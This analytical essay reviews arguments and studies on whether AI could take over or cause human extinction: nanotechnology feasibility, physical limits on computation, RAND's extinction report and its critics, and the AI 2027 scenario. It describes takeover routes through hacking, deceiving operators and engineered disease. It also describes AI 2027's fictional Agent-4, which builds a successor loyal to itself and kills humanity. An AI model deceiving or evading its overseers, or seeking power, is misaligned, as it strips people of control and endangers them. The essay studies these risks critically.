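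Nearly all the collaborators were theorists. In one of their simulations, a tip lowers a pair of carbon atoms onto a diamond surface and is meant to leave them there. Friction can't hold such small objects, so the tip has to bond with the carbon and later break the bond. The pair attached easily to the surface, releasing about 3 electronvolts. Pulling the tip away took about 5, and lifting the carbon back up with it took less energy than leaving the carbon behind. A tip made with germanium left the carbon behind in one simulated attempt out of five, and a tip made with silicon never did. This is roughly Smalley's problem of sticky fingers. The collaborators later reported that the germanium tip worked every time in a more detailed simulation, which titotal finds surprising.

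The only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one group had ever imaged the atoms of the relevant surface, so the team would have had no practical way to check whether it had put anything in the right place. It switched to silicon and used a tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch, but it did not build anything atom by atom. Published work on diamond mostly stops around 2013, although at least two private companies were reportedly still interested ten years later.

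titotal guesses that molecular nanotechnology is at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it is possible in practice. The guess concerns technical feasibility, and titotal accepts that no known law of physics forbids the machines. It also assumes that there is no rapid growth in AI's own intelligence, which is exactly what Yudkowsky expects. So the history of the diamond project gives us a good reason to distrust confident stories about nanomachines, but it cannot tell us how long a superintelligence would need.

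### Other routes to the same power

The usual reply is that even if Drexler was wrong about diamond, an AI might use another route, such as ordinary robots or engineered organisms that rely on the existing chemistry of cells. Ruling out one route does leave the others open, just as the town could still flood from the sea or the reservoir if the river were contained. But the failure of one route should still lower our confidence in the others somewhat. People tend to offer their most convincing example, so if it fails when a specialist examines it, we should be less sure of the alternatives that no specialist has examined.

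A substitute must also do what the nanomachines do in the scenario. They let the AI act on the physical world and free it from the power stations and chip factories that people run, within days and without anyone noticing. An engineered disease could spread quickly, but it would leave nobody to run the power stations. Robots could eventually run them, but a complete robotic economy needs mines, smelters and chip factories, which take years to build and are hard to hide.

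A government's options depend on which route is available. If an AI could take over within a week, officials would have to make sure it was safe before anyone switched it on. If it needed a robotic economy first, they could inspect the factories, limit what the AI controlled and perhaps correct an early failure. They could not rely on a warning, though, because an AI that needed the factories to take over would have a strong reason to behave well until they were finished.

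The order of events is also in dispute. *What if he just said “Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?”* is an online exchange about titotal's findings. One participant says that the AI must develop nanotechnology before it takes over, since otherwise the exercise is pointless, and that building the laboratories could take more than a year. The other denies that nanotechnology has to come first. An AI could take over by other means and develop it afterwards, but then we need a separate explanation of how it took over.

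Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on nanotechnology much less in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare humanity to a chess player who can expect to lose to a much stronger opponent without being able to predict the opponent's moves. In the book's central story, an AI gains control through hacking, money, human helpers, an engineered disease and robots, and advanced molecular machines appear only near the end. Removing the machines would change how the story ends but would not save the people in it. The conclusion now depends more on how much access an AI would have to computers, laboratories and willing people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, still lists nanotechnology beside bioweapons and drone swarms as a possible new danger.

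The chess comparison supports the book's conclusion only if the weaker player has to keep playing. A grandmaster will beat a beginner from almost any normal position, but can't win with only a king left, and the beginner can also refuse to play. The strength of the AI's starting position depends on facts about the world, and we can't determine it by assuming a cleverer AI.

### How much computing does physics allow?

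An AI also needs physical resources in order to think. The clearest limit set by physical law is the one that Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived in 1961. Erasing a bit means putting a memory into a known state, say 0, whether it held 0 or 1 before. This reduces the number of states the memory could be in, so by the second law of thermodynamics it has to increase the disorder of the surroundings by at least as much, in the form of heat. The minimum is

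*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, *E* is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A large data centre for AI may use one gigawatt, or a billion joules a second. The table compares how much computation that power would allow at Landauer's limit with how much it allows using Nvidia's B200 chips, which are AI chips announced in 2024. Each B200 uses about 1,000 watts and performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second on 16-bit numbers. The middle row uses a rough estimate that an ordinary circuit erases 1,000 bits in each calculation.

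| | Joules per operation | Operations per second from one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, at Landauer's limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 3.5 × 10²⁹ |
| A calculation that erases 1,000 bits, at the limit | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| The same calculation on a B200 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.3 × 10²¹ |

The law would allow about 150,000 times as many calculations from the same electricity. The true gap is wider, because a data centre also spends power on cooling, memory and communication. If engineers doubled the efficiency of chips every two years, they would need about 35 years to close a 150,000-fold gap, and they would probably have to abandon today's kind of transistor well before then.

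Even Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. In principle a computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, so that each step can be recovered from the next. Drexler's proposed logic gates would each lose less than 10⁻²¹ joules, about a third of the limit for erasing a bit. This is physically possible provided the gates don't erase anything. Refrigerating an ordinary computer doesn't help, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves.

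The human brain gives a better idea of what is physically possible. It runs on about 20 watts, so a gigawatt could power 50 million brains. Nobody knows how to build a machine that thinks as efficiently, but clearly no physical law prevents one data centre's electricity from supporting an enormous amount of intelligent work. Landauer's limit therefore doesn't rule out the scenario.

The electricity supply is a much nearer limit. With B200s, an AI that used all the world's electricity, about 3,500 gigawatts on average, would have only 3,500 times as much computing power as one gigawatt provides. It would also need the chips, and chip factories take years to build. But these limits on further growth would not stop an AI that was already clever enough to take over while running on existing computers.

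### Can intelligence keep growing?

Many stories of sudden power depend on an AI improving itself, using its greater intelligence to improve itself further, and soon leaving us far behind. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against a version of this assumption in which machines grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they exceed us by as much as we exceed mice. In one model Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

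No real quantity can become infinite, so any such model must fail before the date when its curve becomes infinite. Thorstad recalls a 1960 forecast in which researchers fitted a similar curve to the growth of the world's population and found that it would become infinite in 2026. The curve fitted the past well, but people began to have fewer children, and the population is now a little over eight billion.

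Thorstad gives several reasons to expect AI to slow down too. Good ideas tend to get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took eighteen times as much research effort as it had in 1971. Transistors are also now only about ten atoms wide, and packing more of them onto a chip makes it harder to keep cool.

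His most original argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but it would be strange to say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

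This argument depends heavily on how we measure performance. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player 800 points above should score about a hundred. So when a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a given opponent rise exponentially. Thorstad can reasonably ask which scale matters for taking over the world, but the same question counts against his own use of chess ratings.

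Thorstad thinks that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not produced the evidence it requires. He does not say that such an explosion is physically impossible. His objection is reasonable against the claim that machines will exceed us as we exceed mice, but a dangerous AI might need much less ability than that. Bostrom pointed out that software is easy to copy, so a system only slightly better than the best scientists could become a workforce of millions. Thorstad's argument gives a government some reason to expect AI's abilities to rise more slowly, but it doesn't establish how much ability would be dangerous.

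### Waiting for experiments

However fast an AI thinks, it still has to wait for physical experiments to finish. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 19,000 years of human thinking in a week, but it could run only seven experiments in that time if each took a day and depended on the result of the one before.

Thorstad discusses the arithmetic of such bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest can't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. The table applies this to titotal's guess that nanotechnology would take people another 60 years. It shows how long it would take if an AI did all the thinking instantly and the physical work went no faster.

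| Share of the 60 years that is physical work | Time left if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 years |
| 10% | 6 years |
| 1% | about 7 months |
| 0.03% | about a week |

The project could take a week only if nearly all the difficulty were intellectual. The diamond experiments suggest otherwise, since the team was held up by a surface that nobody could see properly. titotal adds that people still have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain the equipment, and that a good simulation of the chemistry can take a supercomputer days or weeks.

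But a superintelligence could reduce the physical share. It could choose better experiments, run thousands at once, or find an answer in data people had already collected. Something like this happened with proteins. Yudkowsky's early versions of the scenario assumed that an AI could work out how a protein folds, which many people considered hopelessly difficult. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. But it had learned from well over 100,000 structures scientists had determined by experiment over half a century. There is no comparable collection of results on how to build with diamond.

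Experiment time therefore limits the week-long scenario first. Over a few years, the supply of chips and electricity may matter as much. Chip designs could keep improving for decades, and Landauer's limit would become a constraint only after that. Of these obstacles, the laws of physics are the weakest reason to think a takeover is impossible. But showing that no law forbids a takeover isn't enough to show that one is possible, because the other obstacles remain.

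### Who can control the weather?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, objects to the idea that intelligence brings unlimited power. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he calls this idea omnipotence and treats it as one of the mistakes that distort AI regulation. One of his examples is an AI that controls the weather. If we suppose that an AI has this power, we tend to ask what it wants and how we could stop it, and skip the question of how anyone could control the weather.

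Between 1962 and 1983, the US government's Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them. The scientists eventually found that they couldn't distinguish the effects of seeding from what hurricanes do naturally. As water vapour condenses in an average hurricane, it releases heat at about 600 trillion watts, more than 150 times the rate at which the world generates electricity. An AI with a gigawatt data centre could not overpower such a storm.

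A superintelligence might be able to control the weather with little force. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small disturbance can grow into a large change in the weather within a couple of weeks, and some scientists have suggested steering storms with small, well-chosen nudges. But the AI would have to know where each nudge would lead, and small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow in the same way as the nudges. It would need far more weather instruments than exist today, as well as aircraft or other equipment all over the world to deliver the nudges. Greater intelligence would help it use the measurements but couldn't make up for missing ones.

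A network that could steer storms would be dangerous in the hands of a government, a company or an AI. We would want to know who owned it, who could control it and how to switch it off. A treaty that came into force in 1978 already bans the hostile use of techniques for modifying the environment. If no such network exists, regulators have no reason to test chatbots for the ability to cause hurricanes, but they do have a reason to pay attention if somebody starts to build the network.

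Mueller's objection works less well as a general argument that superintelligence would be harmless, because the weather is unusually hard to control. Bank accounts, power grids and human beings all respond to messages, which an AI connected to the internet can already send. We have to ask separately about each thing an AI might control.

### What 81 papers leave out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) tested whether researchers discuss such conditions. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that combined terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction" with AI. They found 233 entries, including 45 duplicates. They kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts, then dropped 29 after reading the full papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81, using a shared list of questions about how each paper defined AI,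 how it estimated time and probability, and which material, institutional and economic conditions it discussed.

They report that almost none of the papers adequately addressed those conditions, which include investment, politics, chips, training data and server farms. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply kept increasing. The exceptions they discuss include Thorstad's article and one by Leggett, who compares an uncontrollable AI to the market economy and asks who owns the machines. They recommend paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to the conditions it would require.

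This is useful evidence that the gap Mueller complains about is common. It also fits the history of the nanotechnology scenario, which circulated for years before titotal asked the experimenters what had happened to the work. But Bareis and colleagues don't say how many papers discussed each condition, so "almost none" could mean three or ten. They also don't report how often the reviewers agreed, which matters because the reviewers had to judge whether a passing mention of hardware was adequate. They have published the list of papers, so someone else could count how many discuss each condition.

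The choice of databases matters more. Much of the debate takes place in books, technical reports and online essays, including Yudkowsky's scenario and the best criticism of it. The review leaves most of this out. Any search for papers mainly about existential risk would also leave most of it out, because researchers who estimate how many chips or power stations AI will need usually write only about that. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their sources don't cover every view and that critics seem to publish elsewhere, but many defenders do too.

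They also go further than their evidence when they conclude that these futures look more like "wishful worries" than like possibilities that policymakers must prioritise. If a paper doesn't mention electricity, its conclusion may be badly supported but still true, and we would have to examine the electricity supply to find out.

A paper doesn't need to discuss every condition. Bareis and colleagues complain that none of the papers they sampled starts from inflation, right-wing populism or the rise of Africa, for example. Someone asking whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would resist correction can leave out all of these, and the supply of chips too. But the sample also includes an article by Leonard Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Anyone who argues for a date has to consider how long it takes to build the factories.

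## RAND's study of whether AI could cause human extinction

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) examined in detail the kind of conditions that Bareis and colleagues found missing from most papers on existential risk. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, comes from RAND, an American research organisation best known for its cold-war work on nuclear strategy. They asked what an AI would have to do to kill every human, and what obstacles it would face.

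### Starting from the opposite hypothesis

Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, and he doubted that such figures help policymakers. His team instead began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They thought people might be too numerous, adaptable and scattered for an AI to kill them all. One good counterexample would refute the hypothesis, just as Gettier's story about the coins refuted a theory of knowledge.

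The team asked whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would want to. Isolating that factor is sensible, because an AI's motives would matter much less if it could not succeed. The team did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, however many people died. They considered nuclear war, pathogens (organisms that cause disease) and geoengineering, which here means deliberately heating the planet. People already study all three dangers, so the findings don't depend on anything like Yudkowsky's nanomachines.

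### Nuclear war, disease and heat

Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that even an AI that fired them all would probably not cause human extinction. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone, and the fallout could not contaminate all the usable farmland. Fires in the places with the most flammable material would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. This comparison is weak evidence, because a nuclear winter could be milder than that disaster and still be too severe for humans to survive.

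The report also discusses whether an AI could start a nuclear war. It concludes that strict safeguards currently prevent this, according to *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. That could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions or if an AI gained unauthorised access. An AI might also deceive the people in charge with false messages or manipulated technical data.

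If the safeguards failed tomorrow, an AI might cause the worst war in history, but the argument that some people would survive would be unaffected, because it depends on how many weapons exist. Physical law does not limit the arsenal to its current size. Edward Geist, also of RAND, says in The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* that extinction would take more and bigger bombs, but that a country could apparently build such an arsenal if it really wanted to. The world had around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

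Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) reports that a study in *The Lancet* names both nuclear war and malicious use of AI as ways humanity could end. Common Dreams' *'Malicious' Use of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) adds that both remain unlikely but that either would be an apocalypse. However, people could survive an apocalypse, and RAND's test was whether there would be any survivors.

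The team was less reassuring about disease. A pandemic that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a pandemic would have to kill all but one person in every two million. He thinks engineered pathogens could probably come close to total lethality, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying that the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

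The team thinks ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move to cooler places, even to the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the plastic we produce each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", though it says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

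Anyone attempting this would also have to avoid detection. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere noticed roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year of emissions of a banned gas that damages the ozone layer. Other researchers later traced much of it to eastern China. Making a few hundred million tonnes over twenty years would mean producing about a thousand times that amount each year, and leaks from production on that scale would probably reveal it.

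The test therefore neither clearly confirmed nor clearly refuted the hypothesis. Geoengineering could kill everyone, but the team found no clear role for AI in it. The team also couldn't tell whether a pandemic, in which AI could play a role, would kill everyone. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a scenario can be worrying without being conclusive. The report adds that a capable enemy might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. Considering each method alone therefore probably understates the danger.

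### What the AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to aim for extinction and control key physical systems such as chemical plants. It would have to persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and didn't notice what it was doing. It would also have to keep running without human maintenance, because society would collapse well before the last people died.

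If all four are necessary, defenders need to block only one. But some routes may not require all four. The Sociable's summary of the minimum requirements for geoengineering leaves out survival without human maintainers, which seems right because the gases would keep heating the planet after the AI had shut down. The AI may not need to aim for extinction either. According to the report, extinction is implausible on these routes unless "an actor" intends it, and that actor could be a person using AI as a tool.

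The four requirements also work as indicators that officials can monitor. Vermeer says that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have seen it scheme and deceive. Deception is the hardest of the four to monitor, because an AI that is good at it may hide that ability. On control of physical systems, RAND warned in a separate paper on robotics that millions of robots might one day be a software update away from "embodying AI-enabled adversaries", though it expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Moon, who worked on the extinction study, derives three further indicators from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

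Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. Most of these measures would be worth taking even if AI never threatened anyone, since people could use the same weapons, gases and diseases. He opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

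### An AI that has already taken over

A month after the report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The organisation objects that the study gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. Its main objection is that RAND's scenarios assume, as a background condition, that people are still running the world when the AI tries to kill them.

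The Observatory points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and a country of nine million surrendered. At that ratio, roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants, about a million deaths would be enough to make the whole world surrender today. An AI that had taken control could then bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

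Much of what protects people in RAND's scenarios would disappear if an AI were already in charge. It would have no inspectors to hide from. Isolated communities could not count on outlasting it, because it would have no deadline. It could keep people working in its power stations until it had robots to replace them. The number of warheads would no longer be fixed. The physical facts about ash and lethality would not change, but they would matter much less.

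The Observatory has identified a relevant condition, but Rotterdam is poor evidence that a takeover would be easy. The Dutch surrendered after several days of fighting, when German troops were already deep inside the country and threatening to bomb other cities. An AI would need some equivalent of that army. The Observatory suggests that it could hack banks and hire people, or use the media to manipulate what we believe so that we hardly resisted. Either might substitute for an army, but each has its own conditions that would need to be checked.

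The disagreement is easier to see in a formula of the same form as the one Ord and colleagues use for flawed safety arguments. Let E be extinction and T an AI takeover. Then

P(E) = P(E|T)P(T) + P(E|not T)P(not T).

RAND mostly studied P(E|not T), the chance of extinction if no AI has taken over. The Observatory argues that P(E|T), the chance if one has, is much higher. All the figures in the table are invented, including the 20 per cent chance of extinction after a takeover and the 0.1 per cent chance otherwise.

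| Chance of a takeover | Risk of extinction after a takeover | Risk of extinction without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.095% | about 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.1% | about 0.1% |

RAND's three routes account for nearly all the risk in the bottom row, but so little in the top row that proving them completely safe would barely change the total. The importance of the Observatory's objection therefore depends on how likely a takeover is, which neither side estimates. The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and says that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it. The Observatory gives up too soon, because investigators can find out, for example, how well banks detect theft or which weapons an intruder could reach through a network.

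A reader commenting on the reply defended RAND, writing that it had deliberately limited its study to techniques that might cause extinction and was not trying to reassure anyone about nuclear war. Even a rogue AI would have limited tools, the reader argued, so the critics should name a strategy that RAND had missed. The answer was that anyone who controls a population can do what they want with it, and that an AI would have billions of years. This assumes that the AI would never lose control to a revolt, a malfunction or a rival.

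The narrow scope is a good defence of the study's findings about each route, but not of Vermeer's more general statement that AI would find it very hard to get rid of us all. The original hypothesis was about any tools an AI might have, and the team examined only three.

### Who intends the killing

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, also wanted to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone. They sort scenarios by who intends the killing rather than by the weapon. Their categories, in order, are killing that nobody intends, then killing intended by a state, by another institution such as a company, by an individual or small group, and by the AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first of them.

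In their story about states, countries program drone fleets to retaliate whenever a neighbour crosses a certain line. Each retaliation crosses another line, and the conflict escalates until almost everyone is dead. Critch and Tsimerman count this outcome as intentional, even if nobody meant to kill more than the enemy. They draw an analogy with the legal rule that someone who shoots at one person and hits another can still be guilty of murder. In the story about institutions, robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a disease after vaccinating its staff.

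The unintended case is the most important one for judging RAND's list. In it, robots become cheap, acquire legal rights and do almost all the work, leaving people with little money and few votes. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve, though no person or machine had the goal of killing them. The machines can run without people and control physical systems, but they don't need to aim for extinction or plan anything in secret. If this could happen, RAND's four requirements are not all necessary for every kind of AI catastrophe.

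This scenario may not be possible, because governments everywhere would have to let farming disappear while their own citizens starved, and people with land and seeds would have to fail to feed themselves. People are also scattered, the same obstacle that led RAND to its hypothesis. Critch and Tsimerman also define omnicide more loosely than RAND defines extinction. Their definition covers killing "all or almost all" humans, so it would probably include a disaster with 800,000 survivors, which RAND would not count as extinction.

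Critch and Tsimerman are right that their categories cover every possible mass killing, since either somebody intends it or nobody does. But that doesn't show that each category contains something possible. Sorting by intention is mainly useful for deciding whom to deal with. Governments could negotiate a treaty about automated retaliation, for example, but a treaty would do little about a small group that wants everyone dead. Better pandemic surveillance would help regardless of who released the disease.

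In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a longer analysis published in October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that catastrophe requires neither hostility nor an explicit intention to harm. They break a typical path to extinction into stages: something goes wrong, it has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, and people fail to survive or recover from the resulting catastrophe. Each transition needs its own evidence, so proof that an AI could shut down a country's power grid would not show that it could permanently stop people from restoring power.

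This is a sound way to organise the question, but it doesn't answer it. Sienicki and Sienicki borrow the term "failure-mode analysis" from engineering, where analysts usually score how likely each failure is and how easily someone would notice it. They give no such scores and don't estimate the probability of extinction. They write the gap between AI's abilities and our means of control as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), but acknowledge that nobody has a common unit for the two quantities, so we can't calculate G.

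### What "we cannot rule it out" permits

RAND's finding about pathogens is easy to misuse, because failing to rule something out may mean that there is good evidence that it is possible, or only that nobody knows enough to rule it out. Wilkes's warning that ignorance is not evidence of possibility applies here too.

RAND's team could truthfully say they had not ruled out extinction whether its probability was one in a million or one in a hundred. Among eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 in the first case and 80 million in the second, so a government should respond to the two very differently.

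The finding justifies more research into what the team could not determine, such as whether isolated communities would survive. It also justifies precautions that are cheap or useful for other reasons, and most of Vermeer's recommendations are of this kind. It justifies neither halting AI development nor continuing it. Vermeer says we should not give up the benefits of AI to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe, but weighing the two requires at least a rough estimate of the catastrophe's probability, which his study was not designed to provide. The Observatory's description of his approach as "wait and see" is unfair, because he wants governments to start reducing several of the dangers now.

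### Outcomes short of extinction

Many of the obstacles that RAND found protect only the last few survivors, so they would not help a government prevent a pandemic that kills a hundred million people. The requirements change again if the outcome is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop the AI systems they depend on.

| Requirement | Extinction by RAND's routes | A catastrophe with many survivors | Loss of control |
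|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching isolated communities | Yes | No | No |
| Running without human maintainers | Yes, except perhaps for geoengineering | No | No, if people keep working |
| Someone who intends the outcome | Yes | No, it could be an accident | No, it could happen gradually |
| Access to important systems | Yes | Yes, for the AI or the people using it | Yes |

RAND's nuclear finding doesn't rule out a catastrophe with survivors, because 12,000 warheads are more than enough to cause one. The AI also need not act alone. According to the Associated Press article, even in the report's pathogen scenario, humans rather than an autonomous AI oversee the attack and carry it out. The Associated Press also reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its systems for research that could have led to biological weapons. Some people may therefore already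 have the intention that RAND lists as a requirement.

Humans could lose control to AI without anyone dying. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a permanent loss of control in which people stay alive and even prosperous but have no realistic way to regain influence over the future. This could happen as institutions gradually handed over more decisions. Benjamin Boudreaux, another RAND researcher, says in The Debrief that for him the existential risk of AI is that we might stop engaging in meaningful human activity. Calculations about ash, lethality and greenhouse gases are irrelevant to both possibilities.

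The relevant evidence concerns what AI systems can do and what people let them do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a set of warning signs, including the deception of human operators, and has a section on those already observed. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would need to be much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. Developers may not be able to predict when a new model will acquire the first four abilities. Access depends partly on the people who deploy a model, who can refuse to connect it to a power grid however capable it is.

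## AI 2027 and assumptions about the pace of progress

RAND asked what an AI would need to kill everyone, but not when an AI might have it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might progress from unreliable assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record in competitions. They and their colleagues call the scenario their best guess and say they are highly uncertain.

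### Two years with OpenBrain

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI models that are especially good at AI research. Each model speeds up the work on the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this speedup with a multiplier. If the multiplier is 1.5, the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Multiplier |
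|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 does much of the routine coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the best research engineers; China steals it a month later | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a better coder than any human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute much | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any human | 50 |
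| December 2027 | Superintelligence | |

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. When evidence of this comes out, a small committee must decide whether to keep using it, and the scenario splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing to China. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, AI systems gradually take over the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and the company builds models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a handful of people control the superintelligence.

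### What the scenario assumes

The dates depend mostly on the multiplier. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that people working without AI would need about three and a half years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. In the scenario, the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 during this step, which cuts the time to about four months. If it stayed at 2, the step would take 21 months, and superintelligence would not arrive until well after 2027.

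AI 2027 does allow for bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Yet research goes only four times faster, because extra coders help less and less and the company still needs computing power for its experiments. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of all AI progress to computing power, and its supply grows at the usual rate, so if algorithms improve ten times faster, overall progress is only about five times faster.

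The table sorts the main assumptions by what they would require.

| Assumption | Breaks a physical law? | Exceeded past performance in April 2025? | Needs unusual choices by institutions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with a thousand times GPT-4's computing power | No | Yes | Enormous investment |
| AI makes algorithms improve 50 times faster | No known law | Yes, by a long way | No |
| A company puts its best model to work on research while keeping it from the public | No | No | No |
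| China merges its leading AI researchers into one project | No | No | Yes |
| Everyone who could stop the company lets it continue | No | No | Perhaps |

Nothing in the scenario breaks a physical law. Even Agent-4 learns far less efficiently than a human brain, needing about 4,000 times as much computation to learn the same things. Kokotajlo and colleagues also accept that research eventually runs into physical limits. They say that if people would have reached those limits in five to ten years, AI working a hundred times faster would reach them in 18 to 37 days. The scenario assumes that a lot of improvement is possible before research reaches those limits.

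The institutional assumptions are harder to classify. Ordinary decisions can produce weak oversight. In the story, OpenBrain has promised to show new models to a British safety institute before deploying them, but the promise covers only external releases, so the institute never sees the models used internally. Any one lapse like this is easy to believe. It is less obvious that the company, the White House and the Chinese government would all fail to stop at the same time, although each could use the others as an excuse.

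The two endings of AI 2027 work like the test of swapping one condition for another. The technology is the same in both until the committee's decision, which leads to extinction in the first ending and survival in the second. The extinction therefore depends on an institutional choice as well as on fast progress, and someone who finds the dates plausible can still reject the first ending.

### How the scenario has fared

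In February 2026, Kokotajlo's team graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast actual progress was compared with the scenario. A measure that took ten months to make the progress predicted for six and a half months scored 0.65. They averaged the scores within each category, such as computing power, and then combined the categories. Depending on how they did this, overall progress was between 58 and 66 per cent of the predicted pace.

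Averaging the individual predictions gives a higher figure, with a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The team trusted this less because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. It had good reason to prefer the lower figure, but it was assessing its own predictions, and the choice of average changed the result by as much as 26 points.

They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule. One exception was OpenBrain's predicted lead of three to nine months, since the best American companies were within about two months of each other. Another was that AI was helping a lot with coding but less with other parts of AI research.

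The grading mainly tests whether existing trends continued. Kokotajlo and colleagues extrapolated those trends to make their forecasts through 2026, and they warned that their later forecasts were much less certain because AI would by then be changing the trends. A good score for 2025 is therefore only weak evidence about what happens once AI does most of the research.

The team's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. When the scenario came out, their median dates for a superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030, although some thought 2027 the most likely year. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved to mid-2028 and Lifland to mid-2030. These dates are for a slightly easier milestone, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers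 than stop using AI for software engineering.

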